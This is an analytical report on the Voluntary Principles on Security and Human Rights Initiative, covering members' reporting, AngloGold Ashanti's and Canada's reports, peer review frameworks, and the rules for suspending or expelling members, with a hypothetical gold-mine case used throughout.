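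According to the summary, NGOs also reported that they were documenting abuses by public and private security forces but lacked the funds to respond as they wished.

### How many members publish

In July 2026, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2024 Annual Reports* web page linked to 40 public reports from members. Twenty-nine came from companies, eight from NGOs and three from governments.

On 17 June 2026, seven weeks after the deadline, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2025 Annual Reports* page listed 18 reports, from 14 companies, three NGOs and the Canadian government. That is fewer than for 2024, but the Initiative adds reports as members submit them, so more may follow. The UK Government's *2024 UK annual report on the Voluntary Principles*, for example, came out on 4 August 2025.

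A rough comparison is possible with the 58 voting members of July 2026, although membership had changed since 2024:

| Pillar | Voting members, July 2026 | Public reports for 2024 | Public reports for 2025, by 17 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 29 | 29 | 14 |
| NGOs | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| Governments | 9 | 3 | 1 |

It is partly a coincidence that there are 29 companies and 29 reports. Repsol, for example, has a report for 2025 but none for 2024. Still, most companies do publish something. The NGO figure looks worse than it is, because the seven NGOs that became full members after April 2025 did not owe a report for 2024.

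Among the member governments, only Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have a public report for 2024. Argentina, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ghana, whose own forces guard oil fields and mines, have none. Neither do Switzerland and the United States, which both sit on the Board. The US Department of State's *2012 Report of the U.S. Government for Voluntary Principles* (2013) was the US government's first public report, and a year later the government urged every other member to publish too.

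The public summary suggests that the missing governments had not reported to the members in private either. It drew on all 36 reports that the Secretariat had received by August 2025, more than three months after the deadline. Companies submitted 26 of these, NGOs seven and governments three. Some governments may have reported later, but if they did not, most of the government pillar did not report at all.

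The same figures show that the choice to publish matters less than it used to. The Secretariat had 36 reports to summarise, and members eventually published 40. Members that write a report therefore generally release some version of it, but how much they remove first is unknown.

### A company's report: AngloGold Ashanti

AngloGold Ashanti, a gold producer with mines in Africa and South America, has subscribed to the Principles since 2007. AngloGold Ashanti's *Report to the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights Initiative* (2026) covers 2025 and follows the numbering of the guidelines, so a reader can compare its answers with the items:

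| Item | What AngloGold Ashanti reports |
|---|---|
| 1–3. Commitment | Commits to the Principles at all operations, attends the Plenary and promotes the Principles in industry forums |
| 4. Policies | Has a board committee oversee compliance and assesses its security framework every year |
| 5. Risk assessment | Rates threats as high in Colombia, Tanzania, Ghana, Guinea and Egypt, where it needs police or soldiers almost permanently |
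| 6. Reporting incidents | Has a whistleblowing platform under outside administration, complaint channels at its sites and, since 2010, a central system for possible violations |
| 7. Private guards | Trains guards in the Principles and is writing specific duties into contracts |
| 8. Investigation and remedy | Investigates every security incident, takes "appropriate remedial action" and gives details of incidents in an annexure |
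| 9. Countries | Gives figures for deaths, injuries and protests at its sites worldwide, with 2024 for comparison |
| 10. Local engagement | Works with Tanzanian police on community policing at its Geita mine and plans a security partnership at Obuasi in Ghana |
| 11. Agreements with security forces | Has had a memorandum with Guinea's mining ministry since 2020, now under review |

Most of these answers describe procedures, as the guidelines allow. The exception is item 9, where the company reports that ten community members died and 19 were injured in connection with interventions by security personnel in 2025, up from no deaths and four injuries the year before. Nine of the ten deaths happened at Obuasi, and a note links them to incidents in which firearms or "less lethal" weapons were discharged. The company also counted 31 community protests, and 29 injuries but no deaths among its own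 security personnel.

AngloGold Ashanti did not have to publish any of this. It could have covered the item by describing a single country without giving figures. Outsiders can now ask what happened at Obuasi, which the anonymous summary does not let them do. The table does not show whether the nine people died on one day or several, or whether police, soldiers or company guards fired. The company refers readers to the annexure for individual incidents.

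The company says much less about investigation and remedy. Under items 6 and 8, it explains how it receives complaints and investigates incidents, but it reports no investigation results, prosecutions or compensation to families. Under item 10, it describes its talks with the police and communities at Obuasi as "progressing positively", but that answer does not mention the deaths.

The company also decides what counts as an incident. AngloGold Ashanti's *2025 at a glance*, a page of performance figures, lists zero reported human rights incidents under the Principles for 2024. Yet the company's report to the Initiative records four community members injured that year in connection with security interventions. Both figures can be correct, because guards may injure someone while using force lawfully. But an outsider who saw only the zero would not know that the company had four injuries to classify.

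### A government's report: Canada

The Government of Canada's *2025 Annual Report to the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights* (2026) also follows its pillar's list. Canada affirms its commitment under item 1 and answers "N/A" to item 2, on progress with a national plan. Its response to item 3 spends several pages on domestic and foreign policy, from the constitution to free trade agreements, much of which could appear in a report to any human rights body.

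Under item 4, Canada describes the courts and two offices that handle complaints about Canadian companies abroad. The Canada Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise, which covers mining, oil and gas, and clothing, began accepting cases in 2021. By April 2026 it had published eleven initial assessments, four final reports and one follow-up. Since 2000, Canada's National Contact Point has closed 32 complaints made under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies.

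These numbers are useful, but the answer leaves out the companies' names and whether any complainant obtained a remedy. Readers have to look up the cases on the offices' websites. The government also announced a review of the Ombudsperson in January 2024. More than two years later, it would only promise a decision "in due course".

Items 5 and 6 cover publicity and outreach. Canadian embassies attended working groups in Brazil and Colombia and helped revive one in Guatemala. The entry on Mexico comes closest to the subject of the Principles. Canadian mining companies there work in areas with cartel violence, and some rely on armed private guards. The embassy "regularly promotes" the Principles to the companies, but the entry includes nothing on whether those guards have hurt anyone.

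Item 6 on the list is about outreach, and Canada reports a great deal of it. Its list of meetings doesn't show whether the outreach changed how a mine is guarded, though this is hardly Canada's fault, since it answered the questions on the list.

### The argument over confidentiality

Defenders of the confidentiality rules argue that people speak more openly in private. The UK Government's *2013 UK Annual Report on the Voluntary Principles* praised the Initiative as an "open and frank forum", and the rulebook justifies confidentiality as a way to encourage "full and open dialogue". For example, the security manager at the gold mine may know that the local police commander has a violent record. The manager might warn other companies in a closed meeting, but probably not if the commander could read about it the next day.

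Safety is another reason to keep reports confidential. The Principles require protection for the sources of allegations, and in a small village the date and place of an incident may be enough to identify a witness. Companies also have to think about lawsuits and the host government, which controls their licences. If every admission became public, their lawyers would probably write the reports, and members would learn less from them.

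Critics reply that outsiders cannot check any of it. FIDH points out that the Initiative has no system for evaluating how well individual companies or governments follow the Principles. Some members have also wanted more openness. The U.S. government, in its *2013 Annual Report of the Government of the United States of America*, described publication as a way to give outsiders more insight into its efforts and more confidence in them.

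The case for secrecy is strongest for names, dates and warnings about particular officers, and much weaker for totals. AngloGold Ashanti published the number of deaths and injuries at each mine without exposing a witness, and other companies could do the same. The legal argument for secrecy also has a gap. The rules allow disclosure when "valid legal process" requires it, so a court could order a company to hand over its confidential report, and a cautious lawyer would edit that report as well as the public one.

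It is hard to establish whether confidentiality makes members more candid. The obvious test is to compare the full reports with the public ones and see what companies removed, but only members can do that, and the rules forbid them to publish what they find. An NGO that noticed the public version left out the four villagers could question the company in private, but it could not use the confidential report to tell the villagers' families.

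## How members' performance is reviewed, and why Oxfam America and Amnesty International left

Oxfam America and Amnesty International left the Initiative about six weeks apart in the spring of 2013. Both were dissatisfied with how it held companies to their promises.

In *Oxfam leaves Voluntary Principles for Security and Human Rights multi-stakeholder initiative* (2013), a statement from 16 April, Oxfam America said it was leaving largely because of the lack of "meaningful progress in independent assurance" after more than ten years of discussion. Independent assurance is a check of a member's performance by an outside party that the member does not control. At the gold mine, for example, an auditor might interview guards and villagers and compare their accounts with the company's records. Oxfam wanted these checks to be a condition of membership, so that a company that refused them could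 not stay.

A month earlier, the members had met in The Hague for their annual Plenary. They talked mainly about outreach and implementation, according to *Participants in the Voluntary Principles Initiative Gather for 2013 Annual Plenary Meeting* (2013), a summary by Foley Hoag, the law firm that then ran the Secretariat.

Amnesty gave notice on 29 May. In a public statement five days later, Amnesty International (2013) said it had worried for some years about the failure to develop "robust accountability systems for member companies". It wanted companies and security providers to answer for their part in abuses, and it no longer believed membership would help. It still endorsed the text, which it had helped to write. It planned to keep using the Principles in its own work as "a solid due diligence framework", while campaigning for mandatory human rights checks by extractive companies.

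Amnesty wanted independent assurance, as Oxfam did, but it also wanted consequences for companies and remedies for victims. If an auditor had visited the gold mine and found that the company never reported the shooting of the four villagers, the company might still have kept its membership, and the villagers' families might have received nothing.

Both organisations had signed the 2006 NGO statement that made their long-term membership depend on progress, so their departures can't have been a complete surprise. Amnesty had also been careful about what it endorsed. The moderator of the 2022 panel had represented Amnesty in the original negotiations, and he recalled in his commentary for IHRB that its position was to "welcome the principles and support the process". In 2013 it withdrew its support for the process but continued to welcome the principles.

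### How the remaining members responded

The British and American governments stayed, and both agreed that the Initiative needed better accountability. In its report for 2013, the UK Government wanted more transparency, better reporting and more opportunities to involve affected communities. It also saw gaps between the Initiative and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main international standard for companies' conduct. The U.S. Government wrote that verification should satisfy both members and the public that companies were meeting their commitments. Neither report mentions that two NGOs had left, and neither government called for outside checks as a condition of membership.

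At an extraordinary Plenary in 2011, several companies had already volunteered to develop and test performance indicators, such as measures of how well a site assesses its risks. They consulted NGOs, governments and John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who wrote the UN Guiding Principles. By 2013 many companies had used the indicators, some with their own staff and some with outside assessors. One company found gaps in its own performance and began to close them, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Summary of Implementation Efforts During 2013* (2014).

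The group had no official status in the Initiative, so other companies were free to ignore its work. Oxfam was presumably referring to this group when it praised the "commendable efforts" of some companies "on the margins". Oxfam still left, because the companies that had volunteered to be tested could also stop.

The NGOs that stayed had different relationships with companies. The Fund for Peace reaffirmed its strong commitment in *Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights* (2014), its report for 2013. The IHRB commentary distinguishes between "flame-keepers", who may criticise companies by name, and "implementors", who work with companies on the ground. International Alert and Search for Common Ground were more committed to practical work with companies as a way to build peace. An NGO that works at a mine every month can see some things for itself, but it may also need the company's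 goodwill to get access.

This doesn't explain why Human Rights Watch stayed, since the commentary counts it among the possible flame-keepers. Human Rights Watch (2021) was still reporting as a member for 2020. At least one organisation, IHRB, also joined soon after the departures. It announced in March 2014 that it had joined (IHRB, 2014) and later described its role as Observer.

In *On the 20th anniversary, Bennett Freeman presents his reflections*, Freeman called the loss of two "especially visible" NGOs a blow to the Initiative's credibility. But he thought the Initiative had "survived, even thrived", and cited its membership of ten governments, 32 companies and 14 NGOs. These numbers show that the departures did not lead to a mass withdrawal, but they are weak evidence that the Initiative recovered its credibility, because companies may also be attracted to an organisation that doesn't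 send auditors.

The Board met in June and October 2013 to work on a three-year strategy. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Voluntary Principles Strategy 2013-2016* proposed to "leverage peer review", with members reviewing one another, to share good practices and deal with problems, and to encourage members to report on their performance. Oxfam and Amnesty had given notice before these meetings, so they had given up their say in the rules that the other members were starting to write for these reviews.

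### Who chooses the measures

Each pillar wrote its own verification framework, a short document on how its members should show they are meeting their responsibilities. The pillars were still drafting them in April 2014. None of the frameworks carries an adoption date, but all three were on the Initiative's website by December 2019. The Board approved new editions in December 2025 and replaced "Verification" in the titles with "Accountability".

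Companies choose their own indicators. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Accountability (formerly Verification) Framework* (2026) suggests six categories to consider:

- the company's commitments
- risk assessment
- public security
- private security
- the handling of allegations
- engagement with stakeholders

It only encourages companies to choose indicators that give a "reasonably accurate" picture. In the private security category, the owner of the gold mine could count the guards who attended a course or the people whom guards had injured. Either would fit, but the number of people injured would be much more useful to the villagers.

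The company can also choose which sites to assess, as long as the sample is reasonably representative. Suppose it has twelve mines, three of them with a history of violence, and assesses four. A proportional sample would include only one of those three, while an auditor looking for abuses would probably start with all three.

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Corporate Pillar Verification Framework* (2019) lets each company choose its own indicators, on the grounds that members apply the Principles in different ways, depending on need and local conditions. The Board kept that passage almost word for word in 2025. The argument has some merit, since an offshore platform has no neighbours who might block its access road, and a measure that suits the gold mine could be useless there. But the Initiative could have set a few common indicators and left the rest to each company. The volunteer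 group had already produced a set that many companies were using.

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *NGO Pillar Accountability (formerly Verification) Framework* gives NGOs the same freedom. Its criteria may also apply to each NGO "at varying levels", because some NGOs work at mines and others lobby for changes in company policy.

Governments have a little less discretion, because they cannot choose which membership duties to measure. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Government Pillar Accountability (formerly Verification) Framework* (2026), a government assesses itself against those duties and against any national plan it has written. It may also assess itself when it reports on the points that other members raised in its last review.

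### Who presents, and how often

In addition to its written report, each full member has to present its work to other members from time to time. The Plenary adopted this requirement in London in 2015, but according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Implementation Review (formerly Verification) Framework* (2026), the presentations became mandatory for all full members in 2019. The framework does not explain the gap. Members could probably decline to present before 2019, because under the older frameworks three volunteers from each pillar presented case studies at the Plenary and the Initiative "invited" the others to present online to a working group.

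Today the Initiative selects presenters in this order:

1. companies that are still Engaged Members
2. members with a significant human rights incident, if either the member or the Board requests a presentation about it
3. volunteers, with preference for those who have not presented recently
4. members that have acquired operations that no one has reviewed
5. members that have never presented, starting with those that joined first
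6. members that have presented before, starting with those that did so longest ago

The priority for incidents may be the most important rule on the list, because it lets the Board call in the gold mine's owner soon after the shooting instead of waiting for the company's turn. But the framework doesn't define a "significant" incident, and an NGO that heard about the shooting would have to persuade the Board or the company to start the process.

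Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rulebook, each full member in the corporate pillar is expected to present at least once every three years. With 29 voting companies, as there were in July 2026, that would mean about ten presentations a year. The newer framework sets no interval, only the order of priority. The Secretariat keeps a register of who has presented, but the framework does not provide for publishing it, so outsiders can't easily check how long any company has gone without a review.

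### What happens in the session

If the gold mine's owner has to present at the next Plenary, it prepares ten to fifteen slides and sends them to the Secretariat at least fourteen business days in advance. The Secretariat may suggest improvements, which the company can ignore. At least seven days before the session, two other full members receive the slides so that they can prepare questions. Only one of them has to come from another pillar, so the reviewers could be another mining company and a government, with no NGO involved.

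The company presents for 15 to 20 minutes, then answers the reviewers' questions for another 10 to 15. Everyone in the room then has up to half an hour to ask questions, with priority for the reviewers. A member may also present online.

Reviewers can ask about any subject, including who shot the villagers, whether the company reported it and whether the same police unit still guards the mine. However, they have only the slides, the answers and what they already know. The framework does not entitle them to visit the mine, interview guards or read the company's incident files. As members, they can request further information, but the company can invoke the exceptions in the Membership Obligations, such as confidentiality.

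The company also has a good deal of control over the subject. It should cover three things:

- security and human rights risks, which it determines in consultation with the reviewers
- its assurance processes, "if applicable"
- innovative approaches and lessons learned

Beyond that, the presentation can cover global policy or a single site. Full members, which have a vote, may choose a site where things are going well, unless the Board has requested a presentation on an incident. Engaged Companies, which are newcomers without a vote, should include at least one challenging operation.

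If time runs out, the Secretariat collects the remaining questions, and the company has 14 days to answer them. The Secretariat posts the answers under the same confidentiality rules as the presentation. It also passes on any recommendations from members within a month.

The framework has no grade, pass mark or follow-up session. The company's answers "should also inform" its later annual reports, but it does not have to accept a recommendation or explain why it rejected one. If the owner of the gold mine gives a vague account of the shooting, the reviewers can question the company further during the session and send recommendations afterwards, but its next review may be three years away.

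A member that keeps refusing to present takes a greater risk than one that gives a weak presentation. Under the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Compliance Review Process* (2026), a sustained failure to engage in these reviews can be a ground for ending membership.

### From Verification to Implementation Review

The Initiative says it renamed the presentations in 2024. The May 2024 rulebook still called them Verification Presentations, so the change must have come later that year. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Guidance on Making a Voluntary Principles Implementation Review (formerly Verification) Presentation* (2025) uses the new name, and the Board approved the current framework under that name in December 2025.

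A comparison of the two sets of rules shows more continuity than change:

| | Rulebook of May 2024 | Framework of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the session | 45–60 minutes | 75–90 minutes |
| Reviewers | At least two, one from another pillar | Two, at least one from another pillar |
| Content | Suggested topics | Risks, any assurance processes and lessons, plus suggested topics |
| Choice of presenters | Schedule by the Secretariat, with the Board's approval | Published order of priority |
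| Recording | No rule | Not allowed |
| Written record | Slides and later answers on the members' website, with the presenter's consent for the slides | The same, plus a register and a brief summary for members who request it |
| Outside check of the presenter's claims | Not required | Not required |

The session is longer, but the Board did not lengthen any of its parts. The talk, the review and the open questions still take 65 minutes at most, which leaves at least ten minutes unassigned. The longer session could be a real improvement if members use that time for questions.

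The guidance on content is a more substantial change. Under the 2024 rules, a company could devote its whole presentation to its training programme. It is now supposed to discuss its risks as well, including any from its ownership structure, such as a joint venture in which a state company controls security. The Initiative introduced this in its 2025 guidance, before the Board approved the new framework. The published order of priority also matters, though the framework bases it on criteria the Initiative had already approved.

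The framework's stated reason for banning recordings is to encourage frank discussion. But a member who misses a session has to rely on a brief summary, available on request, and on slides that the presenter may decline to share. At a Plenary with several breakout sessions, quite a few members may miss any given presentation.

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's list of Membership Obligations describes the review as a way "to facilitate peer learning and peer review", and lists the process for reviewing compliance separately. But the framework the Board approved the same month calls the presentations "at the core, an accountability mechanism", which should let members assess whether the presenter is complying. The procedure fits the first description better, because members cannot assess compliance very well from slides that the company wrote.

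The new name is therefore more accurate, because verification usually means that someone establishes whether a claim is true, and no one had that job under the old rules either. The new name also lowers expectations. Critics could fairly object that a process called Verification did not verify anything, but that objection is much weaker against a process called a review. The Board kept some of the old ambition by using the original definition of verification, "a credible process to verify fulfillment" of members' responsibilities, to define "accountability".

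The process does little for the public by the American government's 2014 standard. Members may be satisfied that a company is meeting its commitments, but outsiders cannot attend the session and receive no summary of it. The new corporate framework helps a little, since the Initiative now posts companies' annual reports publicly unless they are marked confidential.

### One claim under three kinds of check

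Suppose the owner of the gold mine claims that "all guards at the site were trained". The mine has 120 private guards, and the claim leaves out five problems. The police at the gate received no training, because the company doesn't count them as guards. Fifteen guards started work after the course. The security firm added several absent guards to the attendance list without telling the company. Many of the guards who attended couldn't follow the language of the course. And some who understood it still beat trespassers at night.

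The three kinds of check would catch different problems:

| Problem | Company's own report | Presentation to other members | Independent assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police had no training | Only if the company mentions it | Yes, if someone asks who counts as a guard | Yes |
| Fifteen guards arrived after the course | Only if the company mentions it | Perhaps, if someone asks for dates and the company answers fully | Yes, by comparing the payroll with the attendance list |
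| The attendance list is false | No | No, because the company doesn't know | Probably, by interviewing guards |
| Many guards did not understand the course | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the company tested them | Yes, by asking guards when they may use force |
| Trained guards beat trespassers | Only if the company knows and mentions it | Perhaps, if an NGO has heard complaints | Perhaps, if victims are willing to talk |

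The presentation is better than the written report because someone can ask a follow-up question. A security manager who knows about the fifteen new guards would then have to admit it, avoid the question or lie to colleagues he will meet again. A reviewer from another mining company may ask especially good questions, since she has probably dealt with a dishonest security firm herself. But the presentation mostly tests what the company knows and is willing to discuss, so it can't uncover a false attendance list that has fooled the company too.

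An NGO with contacts in the village could add facts that the company lacks. But whether such an NGO is present is largely luck, and it may have to protect its sources.

The auditor has the advantage of access to the payroll, the guards and the village, but could still miss the beatings. Guards can rehearse their answers before an announced visit, and victims may be afraid of losing their jobs or of meeting the same guards again. A low number of complaints would not prove that the beatings hadn't happened because, as the IHRB commentary points out, complaints may fall when people no longer trust the system that receives them.

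Training people also doesn't necessarily change what they do. IHRB's *Have the Voluntary Principles Realised Their Full Potential?* (2010) argued that companies should go beyond "anodyne statistics" on workshop attendance and learn how the training has influenced behaviour. An auditor who checked only the attendance list would learn little about safety, so independent assurance is worth paying for only if the auditor asks better questions than the company did.

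### Outside checks today

The Initiative does not require independent assurance of its full members. Its frameworks let companies choose their own indicators and sites, and the words "if applicable" in the rules for presentations allow for the possibility that a member has no assurance process. The 2024 rules give the Board power to gather its own facts about a company only before the company becomes a full member.

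Some companies have voluntarily paid for outside checks. The summary for 2013 describes two, without naming them. One hired an external social auditor to assess selected sites and to review its policies and training globally and in individual countries. The other had an outside assessor regularly review how individual sites applied the Principles. The current framework still suggests case studies of assurance at particular sites as a topic for presentations, so some members probably continue to commission such checks. The Initiative does not publish how many do.

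Companies also hire outsiders to help them decide what to do, which is easy to confuse with hiring an assurance provider to check whether they have done it. In 2013, one company used third parties to assess the risks in violent areas before it began exploring there. Another hired an advisory firm to help it study its effects on human rights.

A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can choose the firm, the sites and the questions, and can keep the results to itself. The audit might still be serious. Oxfam's proposal would at least have stopped companies from deciding whether to be audited, but the Initiative would also have needed rules on who picks the auditor and who reads the report.

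The second company's results also show that a mine could pass an audit of its own compliance with the text of the Principles while the police outside its gate still posed a risk of abuses. Its assessor found that the risk of abuses by security forces was low at most sites. At some, however, the risk remained higher despite "a high level of compliance" with the Principles, especially where the rule of law and public security institutions were weak.

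Companies have a legal reason to be wary of outside checks. According to the IHRB commentary, companies in the early Initiative wanted to avoid lawsuits over "non-performance", especially while there were no indicators or accepted ways to enforce the standards. An auditor's report that the company had ignored a shooting would help the villagers' lawyers. The 2024 rulebook tries to reduce this risk by having members agree that alleged failures to follow the Principles "are not to be used to support a claim" against a member in court. But the villagers never agreed to this, and a court could order the disclosure of an auditor's report, as it could with a confidential annual report.

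## The rules for suspending and expelling a member

Someone has to start a separate procedure to suspend or expel a member, even one with a weak annual report or an evasive Implementation Review. The Initiative has written three such procedures: a dispute process between members, which dates from 2007; a suspension procedure in the Governance Rules; and the Compliance Review Process of December 2024. They differ most in how far a complaint can go if the Board does not want to pursue it.

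### The dispute process of 2007

The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Participation Criteria* allowed a member to raise concerns about another member's "sustained lack of efforts" to implement the Principles or help others do so. Nobody outside the membership could use the process, which had six steps:

1. The complainant tried to settle the matter directly with the other member.
2. If that failed, it sent a written statement to the Board through the Secretariat. The Board told the accused member at once and gave it 30 days to reply if it wished.
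3. Within 60 days of the complaint, the Board decided whether it rested on reliable information and whether further talks would strengthen the Initiative. If so, it referred the matter to the Secretariat.
4. The Secretariat, or an outside facilitator, held formal consultations between the two sides. These were supposed to take no more than six months unless both sides agreed to continue.
5. Either side could then present the matter to the next Plenary, whatever the outcome of the consultations and even if the other side objected.
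6. The Plenary decided what to do. It could suspend the member or expel it.

The fifth step was the most useful to a complainant because it let an NGO make a company explain itself to the whole membership, even if the Board and the company considered the matter settled. It is less clear whether an NGO could do this after the Board had refused to refer its complaint. The criteria gave the right to members "directly involved in a grievance process" but had no rule on whether a refusal ended the process.

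The Plenary usually meets in March, so the wait depended on the date of the complaint. An NGO that complained on 1 April would finish the consultations by the end of November and reach the Plenary in just under a year. One that complained on 1 October would finish at the end of May, two months after that year's Plenary, and would wait almost 18 months in all unless the Board approved an extraordinary meeting.

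Neither the complainant nor the accused could take part in the Board's decisions on the case, even if it sat on the Board. Any member could ask to read the papers. The company or government in the dispute normally paid for the facilitator, so a small NGO did not have to worry much about the cost of complaining. Members could still criticise one another in public, as long as they did not disclose confidential material.

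The process had no investigative body, such as the panels the NGOs had asked for in 2006. Under the criteria, the Board only had to satisfy itself that a complaint was reliable, and the Secretariat's job was to get the two sides talking. The word "sustained" also made the process poorly suited to a single shooting, however serious, because a company could cite ten years of training courses as evidence of its efforts.

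The copy of the criteria on the Initiative's website differs slightly from the 2007 text. It refers to the Governance Rules, which the members adopted only in September 2011, at an extraordinary Plenary in Ottawa, according to the Voluntary Principles on Security & Human Rights' *Summary of Proceedings of the Plenary of the Voluntary Principles* (2011). Some steps may therefore be later additions.

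All six steps remain, almost word for word, in an appendix to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's 2024 rulebook, and the main rules direct complaints about a sustained lack of effort to that appendix. The appendix has an outdated cross-reference. It refers readers to Section XII for the effects of suspension, but in the 2024 edition that section covers dissolving the Initiative.

### The suspension procedure in the Governance Rules

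Section XI of the 2024 rulebook has a separate procedure for members that neglect the core duties of membership, such as reporting, paying and attending the Plenary. Any full member can start it, and so can the Secretariat, which receives the reports and so knows whose is missing.

The Board must then review the member's conduct, though the rules set no deadline for doing so. If it believes the member has neglected its duties, it sends a letter setting a deadline for correcting this, generally six to 24 months away. A member that misses the deadline may still reach an "other accommodation". Otherwise, the Board may recommend that the Plenary declare the member an "Inactive Participant".

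An inactive member can't vote or take part in Plenaries, working groups or its pillar's meetings. But the rules don't require the Initiative to take a member off its website until the member is expelled, so a suspended company could apparently stay on the public list, and its customers might never learn of the suspension.

An inactive member that wants to return writes to the Board, and the Plenary decides whether to allow it back. If a member has been inactive for two years and has not made reasonable efforts to correct the problem, the Board may recommend expulsion, and the Plenary makes the decision. An expelled member may reapply after twelve months.

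Expulsion normally takes 30 to 48 months from the Board's letter. The member has six to 24 months to put things right and then spends 24 months inactive. These totals exclude the Board's review before the letter and any wait for a Plenary.

Suppose a member stops sending annual reports, and the Board writes to it in September 2024 with a deadline of twelve months. The Plenary could suspend the member in March 2026 and expel it in March 2028, three and a half years after the letter. Expulsion could take longer if the 2028 Plenary is held earlier in the month than the 2026 one, which ran from 24 to 26 March, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative. A Plenary in mid-March 2028 would fall a few days before the two years were up, and the Board would have to call an extraordinary meeting or wait until 2029.

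This patience can be defended when a company has made mistakes at a difficult site. Expelling the company doesn't remove its guards from the mine, and it ends the right of member NGOs to ask about them. A company that expected quick expulsion would also be less inclined to admit its problems. But these reasons don't justify giving a company up to two years to send in a report it could write in a week.

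The procedure works even less well for violence. Suppose that this time guards from a security firm the company hired, rather than police, fire on protesters at the gold mine's gate and kill two. A member NGO asks the company what happened. The company replies within days that the protesters were armed and repeats this in its annual report, but a video later shows that the protesters had no weapons.

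The NGO can notify the Board, but it will struggle to name the duty that the company neglected. None of the six core duties in this part of the rulebook mentions abuses by guards, so the NGO has to argue that the company failed in its broader duty to implement the Principles. The Board could answer that such complaints belong in the dispute process. The company's false reply is just as hard to challenge, because members must respond to reasonable requests for information "in a timely manner", which the company did, and none of the six duties mentions accuracy.

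If the Board accepted the complaint anyway, it would write to the company and give it, say, twelve months. The company couldn't undo the shooting, but it could replace the security firm, train the new guards and correct its statement. The Board would probably then consider the matter remedied, and the Plenary would never vote on it. The company could wait until the twelfth month to do all of this and keep its vote throughout.

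### Who can block a vote in the Plenary

Consensus in the Plenary means that no member present objects. No clause stops the accused member from objecting, so a contested suspension will nearly always go to a formal vote. At least 75% of the full members in each pillar, present or represented by proxy, must then vote in favour.

Imagine a meeting of 30 companies, ten governments and 15 NGOs. The last column shows how the same rule would work if all 58 voting members of July 2026 attended:

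| Pillar | Members at the invented meeting | Votes needed to expel | Votes that block | Votes that block with the membership of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 30 | 23 | 8 | 8 of 29 |
| Governments | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 of 9 |
| NGOs | 15 | 12 | 4 | 6 of 20 |

Three governments can therefore block an expulsion that the other 52 members support. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the threshold is a share of the members present, not of the votes cast. If only six governments attended a meeting, two could block an expulsion.

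The same rule applies when a suspended member asks to return, so three governments could keep a company out after it had sent in every missing report.

Voting by pillar keeps two pillars from expelling members of the third, but it also gives the accused member's peers a veto. To expel the gold mine's owner, at least 23 of the 30 companies would have to agree, and some of them may use the same security firm or fear being expelled next.

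The rules on conflicts of interest can make expulsion harder still. In the Plenary, as on the Board, a member with a relevant financial relationship to a fellow member should recuse itself from votes about that member. The rulebook does not specify whether a member that recuses itself still counts as present. Suppose three of the ten governments recuse themselves, because one collects royalties from the mine and two own shares in the company, and the other seven vote to expel. If the three count as present, only 70% of the governments have voted to expel and the company stays, although no government opposed its expulsion. If they don't count, the governments' vote to expel is unanimous.

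A similar problem can arise on the Board, where a formal vote needs at least two votes from each pillar. If three of the four companies on the Board have joint ventures with the accused company and recuse themselves, only one company vote is left, and on a literal reading of the rule the Board cannot make a recommendation.

The accused member can apparently vote on its own suspension. The recusal rule covers votes about a "fellow Participant", which seems to mean another member, and the Plenary's voting rules contain no other bar. One vote could easily matter among ten governments, though it seldom will among 30 companies. By the expulsion stage, the member has been inactive for two years, so it has no vote and can't attend the Plenary to defend itself.

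### The Compliance Review Process

The Compliance Review Process puts the Board in charge of a complaint almost from start to finish. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Activities Report 2024* (2025) describes this as "Steering Committee carriage" of concerns about members, and adds that the new process followed extensive consultation with them. Under the text of the process, which the Voluntary Principles Initiative has published, the Board may consider four kinds of problem:

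- alleged non-compliance with the Principles, or signs that a member's systems for implementing them have failed
- a merger or acquisition that raises questions
- administrative failures, such as unpaid fees
- behaviour that could bring the Initiative into disrepute, even if it has nothing to do with the Principles

A single incident is enough, so the NGO at the gold mine no longer has to show a sustained lack of effort. But it must convince the Board that the allegation is credible and significant enough to merit action. The Board has complete discretion to decide this, on the grounds that allegations vary widely in credibility and significance.

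If the Board decides to act, it begins a "Multistakeholder Dialogue", in which it gathers information and speaks to whichever stakeholders it considers appropriate. The Board chooses the format, so despite the name, the dialogue could be a single meeting between the Board and the accused company. The Board could also hold a session for the company and its pillar, or invite NGOs and Observers.

The Board next has to sort the case before it has fully investigated it. It asks whether the allegation, if the evidence bore it out, would meet one of five termination thresholds. In the case of the guards and the video, they might apply as follows:

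| Threshold | What it requires | The shooting and the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-implementation | Serious or sustained unwillingness or inability to implement the Principles in good faith | Possible if the company knew the guards had a violent record, but harder to show if this was their first incident |
| Administrative non-compliance | Sustained neglect of duties such as fees, annual reports and Implementation Reviews | No, if the company pays, reports and presents |
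| False information | Deliberately and knowingly giving the Initiative false information | Only if managers knew that the protesters were unarmed |
| Non-engagement | Significant or sustained disregard of efforts to deal with material non-compliance | Not at first, but likely if the company ignores the Board |
| Serious reputational harm | Behaviour that may reasonably be expected to bring the Initiative into disrepute | Probably, once the video is public |

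The threshold for false information fills an obvious gap in the suspension procedure, but it is hard to meet. The company will say that it relied on the security firm's account. The NGO needs evidence such as an email showing that a manager had watched the video before signing the annual report. The NGO's case is stronger if the company doesn't correct the claim after the video appears, because the company can no longer say it didn't know.

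Reputational harm is easier to establish because the company's intentions don't matter. But this threshold protects the Initiative's name rather than protesters, so a shooting caught on video would meet it far more easily than an identical one that nobody filmed.

If the Board decides that the case falls below all five thresholds, it begins a corrective process. It investigates further and may draw up a plan in consultation with the company. The plan might include replacing the security firm or compensating the families. The Board closes the case once the company completes the plan. If the company misses the deadline, the failure counts as a new allegation and the process starts again, possibly on a faster timetable. A company that made a little progress each time could go through the process more than once, although the Board could eventually treat this as sustained disregard.

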